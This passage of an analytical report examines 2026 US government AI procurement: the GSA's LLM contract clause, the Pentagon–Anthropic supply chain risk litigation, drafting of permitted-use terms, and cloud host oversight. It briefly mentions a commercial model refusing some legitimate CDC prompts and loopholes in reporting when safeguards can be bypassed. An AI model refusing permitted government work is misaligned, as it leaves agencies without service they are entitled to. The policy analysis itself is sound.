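A contractor can't use government data to train or improve its models unless the contract expressly allows it. ExecutiveGov's *GSA Memo Sets Data Safeguarding Rules for Contractor LLMs* (2026) adds that the contractor can't use the data for advertising or sell it to third parties. The data must stay on agreed premises or in cloud services cleared under FedRAMP, the federal security programme for cloud suppliers, unless the contracting officer consents in writing. The contractor must also keep the data logically separate from other customers' data. Hosting and technical support firms can access it only as far as the contract requires.

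Contractors worried about losing their own technology because the June draft would have given the government the rights in any improvement derived from its data. The final clause exempts "general capability gains" that neither derive from government data nor reveal it. An agency would find this exception hard to enforce. If a developer's engineers see where a model fails on government work and then improve the next version, an outsider could hardly tell whether the improvement came from the data.

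When the contract ends, the contractor must delete the data and document the deletion. According to Legal 500, this includes backups, caches and the weights of any model fine-tuned (trained further) for the agency. An agency could therefore lose a model it paid for if it does nothing. To move the model to a new supplier, it should arrange this before awarding the contract, and its contracting officer must override the deletion rule in writing.

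### What suppliers must report

| Event | Deadline for telling the government |
|---|---|
| The contractor adds or replaces a model | 30 days before |
| The model's provider retires it | 5 business days after the provider's notice |
| A material change weakens safeguards, increases bias or degrades performance | 7 days |
| The contractor materially violates the clause | 72 hours after it actually knows |
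| A security incident may affect government data | 72 hours after discovery, then daily updates |

The June draft's 72-hour rule covered any incident affecting any contractor or third party that handled government data, even if the data were safe. The final version covers only incidents that affect an LLM used for the contract and may affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the data. The contractor must preserve evidence for 90 days. The GSA also agreed to accept reports that suppliers already file under FedRAMP or other federal cybersecurity rules, which spares them duplicate paperwork, if the reports contain substantially the same information and reach the contracting officer at the same time.

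The seven-day notice is the most useful of these for safety, but also the easiest to avoid. It applies only to a material change that "materially increases" bias, decreases safety guardrails or degrades performance, and the supplier is the first to judge whether a change is material and whether it has one of these effects. The notice probably doesn't cover a flaw that was there from the start. If a developer learns that a simple trick has always defeated its model's safeguards, the model hasn't changed, so the developer may not have to give notice. A drafter could close this gap by adding "or discovers that a safeguard is materially weaker than it had stated".

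The 72-hour notice of violations has a similar weakness, because a contractor that never looks for violations may never have actual knowledge of one. The agency can do some checking itself. MeriTalk reports that a system that reasons or acts in several steps must give the agency an audit trail and a summary of the steps it records. The supplier needn't explain the model's internal reasoning.

### Foreign control and open models

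The March draft banned AI components that non-American entities made, developed or controlled. After industry criticism, the GSA replaced the ban with a duty to maximise the use of American systems. The final clause keeps that preference and requires contractors to disclose, after due diligence, whether anyone has modified or configured the model at a foreign government's request or to comply with its requirements. Read literally, the disclosure requirement covers both a Chinese model trained to follow censorship rules and an American model that its developer adjusted to comply with the EU's AI Act, so the agency would have to decide which disclosures matter.

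A "fully open" model, whose developer publishes the weights, code and training data, is exempt from the flow-down of terms on foreign origin and control, but an open-weight model, whose developer publishes only the weights, is not. The publisher of either kind seldom handles government data, so flow-down usually wouldn't apply to it anyway. The exemption matters more to the cloud host that runs the model, since the host does handle the data. Few leading developers publish their training data, so the exemption will probably help few hosts.

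The GSA also has a supply chain clause, 552.540-71, that covers products of every kind. It lets the agency warn a contractor about foreign ownership or influence and temporarily remove a product while it investigates, according to GSA's *Upcoming RGO Acquisition Changes* (2026).

The Pentagon has a stricter rule for companies. A memorandum by its contracting policy chief, Tenaglia (2026), restates a statutory ban on entering, renewing or extending contracts with Chinese military companies. But a contractor can download a Chinese open-weight model without signing a contract with anyone. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees recommended barring Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work. Compliance with such a ban would be hard to check, because developers often build new models by fine-tuning open ones. The drafters would have to decide whether an American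 model derived from a Chinese one counts as Chinese.

### Political neutrality and memorandum M-26-04

In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only LLMs that follow "unbiased AI principles", which require models to seek the truth and be ideologically neutral. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-26-04, which explains how agencies should carry out the order through their contracts. The memorandum binds agencies, and it affects suppliers only through the contract terms that agencies demand.

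The GSA's June draft turned the principles into detailed duties. The model had to be a "neutral, nonpartisan tool", and the contractor couldn't introduce partisan bias through training data, system prompts or other settings. The Coalition answered that contractors who only integrate or resell a model can't guarantee its neutrality. Civil liberties groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy & Technology, objected because they feared officials would punish suppliers when a model gave answers the officials disliked.

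The final clause requires "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity when users want factual information, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty. This duty is better because a supplier can document its efforts, whereas a single answer out of millions might have breached the June wording. Some of the old language remains. Contractors must still supply documents tied to the unbiased AI principles on request, and the government can test for "unsolicited ideological content", which Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation says could mean very different things to different people. As long as the order stands, an agency could also add stricter neutrality terms.

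### Why the clause binds before the rulemaking is complete

The GSA's deviation is a "class" deviation, so it covers a whole class of contracts. Koses' memorandum requires GSA staff to use the deviation's text instead of the codified regulation, but it puts no duty on suppliers. A firm becomes bound by the clause when an official puts it into a solicitation and the firm signs the resulting contract.

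The clause therefore takes effect in different contracts at different times. It applies to new GSA solicitations issued from 19 October 2026. Contracting officers can add it to older solicitations and existing contracts, but the regulation requires "appropriate consideration" for changing a contract already in force, so the supplier must get something in return. For the Federal Supply Schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts open to many agencies, the GSA makes such changes by revising the standing solicitation and modifying contracts in bulk. It scheduled the revision with the AI clause for 6 November, according to Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

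PSC had asked for a phased start, but the GSA set a single start date for new solicitations, three weeks after publishing the final text. Palantir argued that the GSA has no independent authority to issue a governmentwide rule and should withdraw it. A supplier that agrees should object before it bids, because American courts generally refuse to hear complaints about a solicitation's terms that are first raised after the deadline for offers. The coming rulemaking will have its own comment period, when suppliers can again seek changes.

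### Defence purchases

The deviation covers the GSA's own purchasing. It should also apply when other agencies order through the GSA's governmentwide contracts, as Holland & Knight's *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules For LLM Contractors* (2026) predicted for the June draft. But the Pentagon, which dominates federal AI contracts, signs many of its largest deals itself, so the best-developed American clause probably leaves most federal AI contract spending uncovered.

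The Pentagon published its own contract templates on 20 October 2026, but they bind a supplier only once it signs a contract that contains them. The bill by Senators Banks and Gillibrand, S. 5601, would instead impose its duties by statute. It would also require reports of stolen model weights, which the GSA clause's 72-hour notice rule probably doesn't cover if no government data is taken. Thieves could study the stolen model for weaknesses and use them against the agency.

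### The clause applied to the example order

Suppose the ministry in the example order is an American civilian agency buying through the GSA. The clause binds the integrator in full. How far it binds the other three firms depends on how they divide the work.

| Firm | If the developer runs the model | If the host runs a copy of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Integrator | Bound by the whole clause | Bound by the whole clause |
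| Model developer | Bound through flow-down | Not bound, because it never handles government data |
| Cloud host | Bound through flow-down | Bound through flow-down |
| Evaluator | Usually not bound | Usually not bound |

The clause does not cover an evaluator that tests only with invented prompts. It may not cover one that handles government data either, because it adopts only four task categories from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and omits the separate category for testing and evaluation. It may cover an evaluator that monitors the live service, since NIST counts evaluators among those who operate and monitor a system.

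The more serious loss concerns the developer. Suppose the host runs a copy of the model, and the developer offers a new version that is faster but easier to trick into revealing personal records. The integrator gives the ministry 30 days' notice of a new model, then installs it. The integrator doesn't know about the weaker safeguard, so it gives no seven-day notice. The developer knows but has no duty under the clause to tell anyone. The evaluator might find the problem if the integrator pays for a new test.

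Even when flow-down works, it can be slow. If the host discovers a breach on Monday morning and its subcontract repeats the 72-hour deadline, it can wait until Thursday morning to tell the integrator. The integrator may then argue that its own 72 hours start at that point, so the ministry might not hear about the breach until Sunday, six days after the discovery. The deadline in the subcontract should be much shorter, perhaps 24 hours, and the prime contract should say that everyone's deadline starts when a subcontractor discovers the breach.

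Using two triggers for flow-down would remedy the developer's silence. Any company that holds the data should have to protect it, as Nvidia argued. Any company that can change the model should have to disclose changes and known flaws, even if another company holds the data. The integrator can write these disclosure duties into its contract with the developer, but the developer may refuse them for a sale of only $10 million a year. The ministry would do better to require the developer's signed commitment in the solicitation, when several integrators and developers are still competing for the order. This wouldn't work for an open-weight model whose publisher signs nothing, so the integrator should have to test each version of such a model itself before installing it.

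### Rules in other countries

Other governments rely more on optional contract wording or on general law.

| Text | Whom it binds | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|
| GSA clause | The contractor, and subcontractors through flow-down | Yes, in covered GSA solicitations since 19 October 2026 |
| UK Procurement Act 2023 | Mainly public buyers | Yes, but it contains no special terms for AI |
| Australian AI model clauses | The seller, if the contract includes them | No |
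| EU model contractual AI clauses | The supplier, if the contract includes them | No |
| EU AI Act | Developers, suppliers and users within its scope | Yes, except for systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes |

Britain's Procurement Act, in force since February 2025, regulates how public bodies award and manage contracts. For most contracts above £5 million, the buyer must publish at least three performance indicators and assess the supplier against them at least once a year. A British ministry placing the example order would have to write its own terms on training data or model changes. But it could make prompt notice of model changes one of the published indicators, so that the supplier's other public customers could see its lapses.

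Australia's Digital Transformation Agency offers model clauses for agencies to copy. They cover purchases of AI systems and sellers' use of AI in providing a service, such as when a consultancy drafts a report with a chatbot. The GSA clause deliberately leaves out most of this use by sellers. The Australian approach suits an agency that worries about who else sees its documents, though it covers many firms that don't think of themselves as AI suppliers.

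Singapore has used service agreements with commercial AI firms for less sensitive work, according to a parliamentary answer by its communications ministry, MCI. For sensitive data, agencies can fine-tune open-source models but must run them on government machines. This avoids many of the problems of supervising a supplier, but the government has to do the supplier's work itself. China's guidelines for large models in government are primarily a "basic reference" for government departments, according to CSET's translation, *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2026).

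The EU combines optional contract clauses for public buyers with a binding statute, the AI Act, which applies to suppliers whatever their contracts say. The model contractual clauses come in a full version for high-risk AI and a lighter one for other systems. They cover matters such as risk management, documentation and human oversight, but leave payment, liability and intellectual property to the main contract.

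The Act's defence exclusion depends on how the AI is used. If the ministry in the example order is a defence ministry and the firms built the service only for it, the Act doesn't apply. If a welfare agency later adopts the service, the Act applies to that civilian use. A general-purpose model that the developer also sells to banks and hospitals should remain covered even while an army uses it.

For those models, the Act supplies much of what the GSA clause lacks. Article 53 requires the developer of a general-purpose model to give firms that build on the model information about its capabilities and limits, and to keep that information current. The duty doesn't depend on who handles government data, so it would apply to the developer in the example order even if the host ran the model. It has no fixed deadline like the GSA's seven days, and it exempts many open-source models. An EU ministry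 could set a deadline by contract, and would find this easier to negotiate than its American counterpart would because the developer already has to produce the information.

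## Deciding who controls how the government uses a model

The final GSA clause protects government data in detail but doesn't settle what an agency may do with a model it buys. Permitted-use terms are the contract terms that set those limits. They caused the most serious dispute so far between a government and an AI supplier, in which the Pentagon excluded Anthropic from its contracts and two federal courts reached opposite results.

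### Three ways to write the term

A drafter can let the government use the model for any lawful purpose, accept the supplier's list of prohibited uses, or rely on limits that the law sets for every supplier.

The case for "any lawful use" is mainly about accountability. Officials and soldiers answer to ministers, legislators and courts, while a supplier answers to its owners. If a private firm could block a lawful mission, it would hold a power that voters never gave it. CGTN (2026) reports that Todd Blanche, the acting US attorney general, argued in April 2026 that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the Department of War, "not a tech company". Thayer (2026) makes a practical argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects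 to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of mission-critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses. A commander has to know before an operation whether the model will work, and can't stop to compare suppliers' policies during it.

A supplier's own list of prohibited uses makes most sense where it reflects what the model can't do reliably. The developer trained and tested the model and usually knows its failures better than the buyer does. Aircraft makers similarly set limits on speed and load, and nobody regards those limits as a veto over the air force. The list can also cover uses that the law does not yet address. A supplier may also list uses that it thinks are wrong. Such an objection can be a good reason to refuse a sale, but the supplier's technical knowledge gives it no special authority on moral questions.

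Limits fixed by law are not open to negotiation between a government and its suppliers. The EU's AI Act, for example, prohibits social scoring whichever firm built the system. Suppliers can't win an order by dropping such a limit, and officials can't punish the one supplier that insists on it. An elected legislature makes the decision, which addresses the Pentagon's complaint about unelected executives. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for regulation that covers all American frontier AI companies, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. But legislatures are slow and tend to exempt the most disputed uses, as the EU did when it excluded defence from the AI Act. Until a legislature acts, a ministry must accept one of the other two options or write its own limits.

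### The Anthropic dispute

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. The fullest account of what followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's July 2025 contract with the Pentagon was to run for two years. The company's usage policy for defence work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic couldn't see whether the Pentagon followed the policy and had no technical way to enforce it.

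That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law doesn't address. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, issued a memorandum requiring an "any lawful use" term in every contract through which the department buys AI services.

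Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, later gave the court an example of what worried him. He said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the company's prohibitions. Relations worsened after an Anthropic executive, speaking to one of the Pentagon's software vendors, questioned Claude's use in an overseas operation. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), media reports that Anthropic put in the court record identify the operation as the January capture of Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

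Events then moved quickly:

- On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.
- On 26 February Amodei refused publicly.
- On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and some others to phase it out. Little more than an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic.
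- On 3 March Hegseth signed formal determinations under two statutes. The notice reached Anthropic on 4 March, the same day that Michael emailed Amodei to say they were "very close" to a deal.

A supply chain risk designation is a finding under US law that lets an agency exclude a product or supplier from its systems and contracts on security grounds. CGTN reports that Anthropic was the first American company to receive one publicly.

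Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (Dorf on Law, 2026) explains that it had to, because only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can review one of the designations, and that court generally can't hear the company's other claims first. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March, but the D.C. Circuit declined on 8 April to suspend the designation before it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the D.C. Circuit weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war. Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August, and the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September.

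On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, either by the same three judges or by the full court. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). By 5 December the full court had not announced a decision. Morse (2026) predicts in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are thin evidence for a forecast, so a drafter should plan for either outcome.

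The Pentagon has not softened its position. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Michael said on CNBC on 20 November that a supplier whose terms rule out weapons development is a risk to a department whose other suppliers develop weapons. RedState, which does not criticize the ruling, lists weapons development among the uses Anthropic allowed. If that is right, Michael's argument does not apply to Anthropic, though it would be a strong one against a supplier with such terms.

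### Why the two courts disagreed

Much of the difference comes from the wording of the two statutes, the 2010 one in the California case and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA).

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person may do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
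| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |
| Position in early December 2026 | Permanent injunction against the government | In force, with a rehearing request pending |

Lin read section 3252 as a law about covert attacks. A 2010 Senate report described the danger as counterfeit or malicious code, and the Pentagon's 2012 instructions referred to foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and Lin argued that stubbornly insisting on a contract term didn't make a firm an adversary.

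The D.C. Circuit's majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Under that reading, manipulation does not require an adversary, and the supplier's motive is irrelevant. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and in the majority's view that training manipulates how the product works. Katsas wrote that the court had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but he considered manipulation a "certainty" because Anthropic restricts the model deliberately.

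Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific words before it. Here those words include "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", so Henderson would have limited "otherwise manipulate" to subversive or deceptive acts. According to National Law Review, she warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforces a restriction it dislikes, even a lawful one applied in good faith. Frazier (2026) similarly objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary for key points when Congress's words described a different kind of threat.

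The text gives the majority some support, since Congress attached "maliciously" to only one verb in the list, and a supplier could extract data without wishing anyone harm. The consequences of the majority's reading are harder to defend. National Law Review points out that a software firm could "deny" the government access if it can cut off a customer for non-payment, and could "manipulate" its product if it can send out updates. Almost every cloud provider can do both. If the definition covers nearly every supplier, the only real limits on the power are the statute's other conditions, chiefly that exclusion must be necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

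The majority applied the second of those conditions leniently. The Pentagon could have ended Anthropic's contracts in the ordinary way or reviewed Claude's uses system by system, but the judges accepted its preference for a "clean break" that avoided the delay and expense of such a review. They also doubted that the designation had done the company much extra harm, given reports that its valuation had risen above $900 billion. Lin, applying the parallel condition in section 3252, found no sign in the record that anyone at the Pentagon had considered a milder measure.

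### Procedure and free speech

The statutes' wording explains less of the disagreement about procedure. Both laws require officials to take certain steps before excluding a supplier. Under section 3252, the secretary must tell Congress which less intrusive measures the department considered, but Hegseth's letters to congressional committees omitted this. The Pentagon's rules also require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was still negotiating with Anthropic. Lin held that these errors mattered because fuller information might have changed Hegseth's mind. Michael's main fear in his four-page memorandum was that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government later conceded that it had no evidence Anthropic could do this, and the company could have explained this in advance.

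FASCSA requires notice to the supplier before an exclusion, and the Pentagon skipped that step too. The D.C. Circuit's majority called the omission harmless because notice would not have affected the decision. It also held that a chance to respond afterwards satisfied constitutional due process, since the government had a legitimate need to act fast. The Pentagon responded to Anthropic on 3 June by reaffirming the designation, according to Foretek (2026), in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*. The ruling badly weakens the notice requirement, because an agency that has clearly made up its mind can now argue that hearing from the supplier would have been pointless. Those are the cases in which a supplier most needs a hearing. To give a notice rule effect, a drafter should provide that an exclusion made without notice lapses after a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, unless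 the agency completes the missing steps.

The two courts drew opposite conclusions about free speech from largely the same events. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. Hegseth's announcement accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael's memorandum attributed the rising risk partly to the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The D.C. Circuit found no causal link between Anthropic's advocacy and its exclusion. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without retaliation, and the Pentagon had kept negotiating after Amodei published essays on the subject. The majority concluded that the company was excluded because it refused a contract term. In their April order, all three judges, including Henderson, had already attributed the designation to a refusal by Anthropic. The Volokh Conspiracy's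 *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces that order.

The courts reviewed different actions, which explains part of this. Lin also reviewed Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic, which the government conceded had no statutory basis. Those measures went far beyond choosing another supplier and are hard to explain as the end of a contract negotiation. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the narrower FASCSA decision. Even so, it's hard to believe that Anthropic's public statements were a substantial reason for one designation but had nothing to do with another signed on the same day. The full court could resolve this if it takes the case.

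For now both rulings stand. The injunction doesn't require the Pentagon to buy from Anthropic, and under FASCSA the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its contracts. According to Mondaq, the ban binds a contractor only when a contracting officer applies it in writing to a particular contract, and it covers work done to perform that contract. If the ministry in the example order were the Pentagon and the developer received such a designation, the integrator would have to replace the model in the service, and the developer would lose its $10 million a year. The integrator could probably keep using the model in its own accounts department, but it would have to be able to show that the two uses were separate.

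### Safeguards built into a model

A developer can limit how a government uses its model through the contract or by training the model to refuse certain tasks. A contractual limit depends on the customer's honesty, particularly on a classified network that the developer can't monitor. Training is the stronger safeguard for the uses that worry people most, such as help with biological weapons, because the model refuses no matter who asks.

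The D.C. Circuit's ruling bears directly on this kind of safeguard. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery. The majority found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. It also relied on past refusals that Anthropic had since fixed, including one in which the ordinary commercial model rejected some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national security functions that the department considered necessary and allowed by contract, according to the Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

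Lin, by contrast, found Claude no riskier than any other model whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect. The evidence showed that a deployed Claude model doesn't change and that Anthropic can't alter it or shut it down. To change its behaviour, the company has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before they install it. Lin's reasoning seems right about secret sabotage, but it doesn't fully answer the majority, because testing can reveal that a model refuses a task without giving the Pentagon a model that performs it.

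The ruling creates a conflict for anyone drafting a safety standard. The GSA clause requires suppliers to report weakened safeguards, but under the majority's reading of FASCSA, the safeguards a developer trains into its model to satisfy that clause could be grounds for excluding the developer as a supplier. The ruling doesn't, however, make safeguards unlawful or require any agency to exclude a model that has them.

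To reduce the conflict, the contract should list the required safeguards in the product's specification. The majority was concerned about functions that the Pentagon thought its contract allowed, so an agency would find it harder to call a refusal a risk if its own contract required that refusal. The developer should also disclose every other category of task that it has deliberately trained the model to refuse, and the agency should test for these refusals before accepting the model. However, a contract can't override FASCSA, and a later secretary might disagree. Congress could settle the matter by excluding from "manipulate" any safeguard that the supplier disclosed in writing and the agency accepted.

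### The terms other developers accepted

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of Anthropic's exclusion and soon published extracts. The agreement allows the Pentagon to use the system for all lawful purposes, with conditions. The system may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Intelligence work must comply with the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and other existing rules. In early March, after public criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a term prohibiting intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sources.

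OpenAI said the arrangement gave more protection than earlier agreements for classified work, because OpenAI kept control of its safety systems and supplied the model only through the cloud. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called it "safety theater". Both companies had an interest in their own version, so the wording of the agreement is a better guide than either company's account.

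The weapons term adds little to existing rules because it applies only where another rule already requires human control. One of the most important of those rules is the Pentagon's own directive on autonomous weapons, which calls for appropriate human judgment over the use of force but doesn't ban such weapons. The department can rewrite the directive without asking Congress. Anthropic's prohibition applied regardless of the directive.

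The March surveillance term goes further. American agencies can often buy personal data that they would need a warrant to demand, so a ban on using purchased data to track Americans could stop otherwise lawful tracking. But the term covers only intentional surveillance, so an agency could still gather information about Americans while looking for somebody else. It also begins by referring to consistency with applicable law, so a government lawyer could argue that it forbids only what the law already forbids.

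A government's contractual promise to obey the law has some value even when it adds no new limit. The supplier could treat an illegal use as a breach of contract and stop work, whereas an ordinary citizen may be unable to challenge a secret programme in court. To do this, the supplier has to find out about the use and have a contract that doesn't let the government's lawyers alone decide what is lawful.

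If a contract requires the government to follow "applicable law", its limits change with the law, so if the legislature legalises a form of surveillance, the contract permits it from the same day. A contract can instead refer to the law as it stood at signing, so that later changes don't affect its limits. OpenAI has said that its agreement refers to current laws and policies and would hold the Pentagon to them even if they were later relaxed. A drafter who wants that result should state it explicitly rather than rely on a list of statutes and dates to imply it. For example, the contract could require the government to follow the law at signing or the law at the time of use, whichever is stricter.

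Other developers also accepted broad permission. The Pentagon's agreements of May 2026 are for "lawful operational use", which leaves open whether any of the other companies negotiated conditions like OpenAI's. The agreements do show that a supplier's list is weak when rivals will sell without one. Hegseth made the same point to Anthropic's representatives in February, telling them that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who would never claim a veto.

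### The licence in the March GSA draft

For a few months, civilian agencies seemed likely to adopt the Pentagon's approach too. The GSA's draft clause of March 2026 would have required contractors to grant the government an irrevocable licence to use their AI systems for "any lawful Government purpose". It would also have barred a system from refusing a task because of the supplier's discretionary policies.

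The second requirement, the ban on refusals, was more far-reaching. A licence stops the supplier from suing or closing the account, but it can't make a model answer. A ban on refusals affects how the developer trains the model. Few developers train a separate model for each customer, so a small agency's contract could have put pressure on the developer to weaken safeguards in a product that banks and schools also use. A reseller could have complied only if the developer agreed to change the model.

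The GSA removed the licence in its June draft, and the final clause doesn't restore it. The supplier's acceptable-use policy can therefore still limit how a civilian agency uses the model where the contract doesn't override it. The supplier can't materially change its terms on its own after the award, so the agency should read the policy and raise any objections before then.

### Two terms for the example order

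Suppose the ministry in the example order is an interior ministry. After a week of protests, it wants the service to identify everyone who attended. It has bought phone location records for 40,000 people from a data broker and plans to match them with social media profiles. Assume national law allows the purchase and requires no warrant. The request is lawful, but many people, perhaps including the developer's staff, would call it mass surveillance.

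The simplest term follows the Pentagon's approach:

> *Version A.* The Ministry may use the Service for any purpose that is lawful at the time of use. No supplier may restrict or suspend the Service because it objects to such a purpose.

Under version A, the matching can start that afternoon. Neither the integrator nor the developer has grounds to object, and the developer may never learn of it. A dispute could arise, however, if the developer has trained the model to refuse such tasks. The ministry would say that a supplier has restricted the service, and the integrator would reply that it supplied the model as it was and that nobody added restrictions after the ministry signed. Version A therefore needs a list of known refusals, and the integrator needs a corresponding promise from the developer. Without that promise, the integrator could be in breach because of a decision the developer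 made a year earlier.

The other version sets a limit but denies the supplier the power to enforce it alone:

> *Version B.* The Ministry shall not use the Service to identify or track people by analysing personal data about more than 1,000 people in any 12 months, unless a court has authorised the search. This limit applies even if other law permits the use, now or later. In an emergency that threatens life, the Ministry may begin at once but must apply to the court within 72 hours. A supplier that suspects a breach may refer it to a judge with security clearance, who shall decide within five working days. The supplier shall keep the Service running until the judge decides.

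Version B stops the protest search unless a court approves it, and a later law that made such searches easier wouldn't change that. The ministry could still investigate a few people suspected of violence. If it had evidence of a planned bombing, it could search all 40,000 records immediately and justify the search within three days. The 12-month total prevents the ministry from splitting one large search into 40 small ones.

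The threshold is arbitrary, though. A search for the sources of 900 journalists would fall below it, so a careful drafter would add a lower threshold for groups such as journalists, lawyers and opposition politicians. Version B also depends on somebody noticing a breach. On a classified system, the developer usually won't see the ministry's prompts, so it can't refer a search to the judge. The contract would have to give the judge or another cleared outsider access to the usage records.

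Version B addresses most of the Pentagon's argument. Under it, no company can halt a mission or demand a phone call in the middle of one, and both sides know the limit before they sign. The remaining objection is to any limit stricter than existing law. Governments accept such limits in other contracts, but a defence ministry could reasonably answer that its legislature has already decided what the limits should be. That answer is weaker for a use that didn't exist when the legislature last considered the subject, which is probably true of matching 40,000 people's movements with their opinions in an afternoon.

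The ministry should put version B in the solicitation, so that every bidder offers the service on the same terms. If the ministry waits for a developer to ask for the limit, a rival willing to accept version A will probably win the order. A Pentagon contracting officer doesn't have this choice while Hegseth's directive of January 2026 stands. Congress would have to impose the limit instead, and the limit should bind the department directly, so that it applies whichever company supplies the model.

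## Setting duties for compute suppliers

A cloud host may be well placed to notice when a ministry breaks a limit on its use of AI, because the work runs on the host's machines. How much the host can observe depends on how the ministry buys its compute, and a rule that doesn't account for this will require reports that no host can write.

### What a host can observe

In an ordinary cloud service, the host rents out machines that it owns and runs. It knows who holds each account, which services the account uses, how much chip time and storage it consumes, and in which data centre. It needs most of this information for billing. Its engineers may also be able to read data that customers haven't encrypted with their own keys, though hosts usually promise not to. If the host runs the AI model as a service, prompts pass through its software, and the host can scan them for abuse where the contract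 allows.

Confidential computing prevents a host from reading its customer's data, though the host still has its billing records. A processor normally has to work on unencrypted data, but here the data is unencrypted only inside a protected part of the hardware that the host's administrators can't open. The customer can first request an attestation from the chip, which is a signed statement of the software it has loaded.

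A classified or isolated region is a group of data centres cut off from the host's public cloud and run by staff with security clearances. These staff may know what an agency is doing but be forbidden to tell head office. Google planned for this in Project Nimbus, the Israeli government's cloud contract with Google and Amazon. According to The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025), internal documents describe a team of cleared Israeli employees who would receive information that Israel barred them from sharing with the company.

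A firm that sells chips outright knows the buyer, the quantity and the delivery address. After the sale, it may hear about repairs, but it can't see how the chips are used.

| Arrangement | Realistic duties | Unrealistic duties |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloud | Identify the customer, record capacity used, limit location, log staff access, keep the service running | Certify the purpose of every task |
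| Confidential computing | The same, plus attestation of the software | Screen files or prompts |
| Classified region | The same, if cleared staff can report to a cleared official | Report uses to head office or the public |
| Chips sold outright | Identify the buyer and delivery address, supply security updates | Record use or limit location after delivery |

Access logs and location limits mostly protect the ministry from its host and from foreign governments. Capacity records are more useful to somebody checking on the ministry, but only if they identify the unit behind each account, since "Ministry of Defence" could mean a payroll office or an intelligence service.

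### Microsoft and the Israeli military

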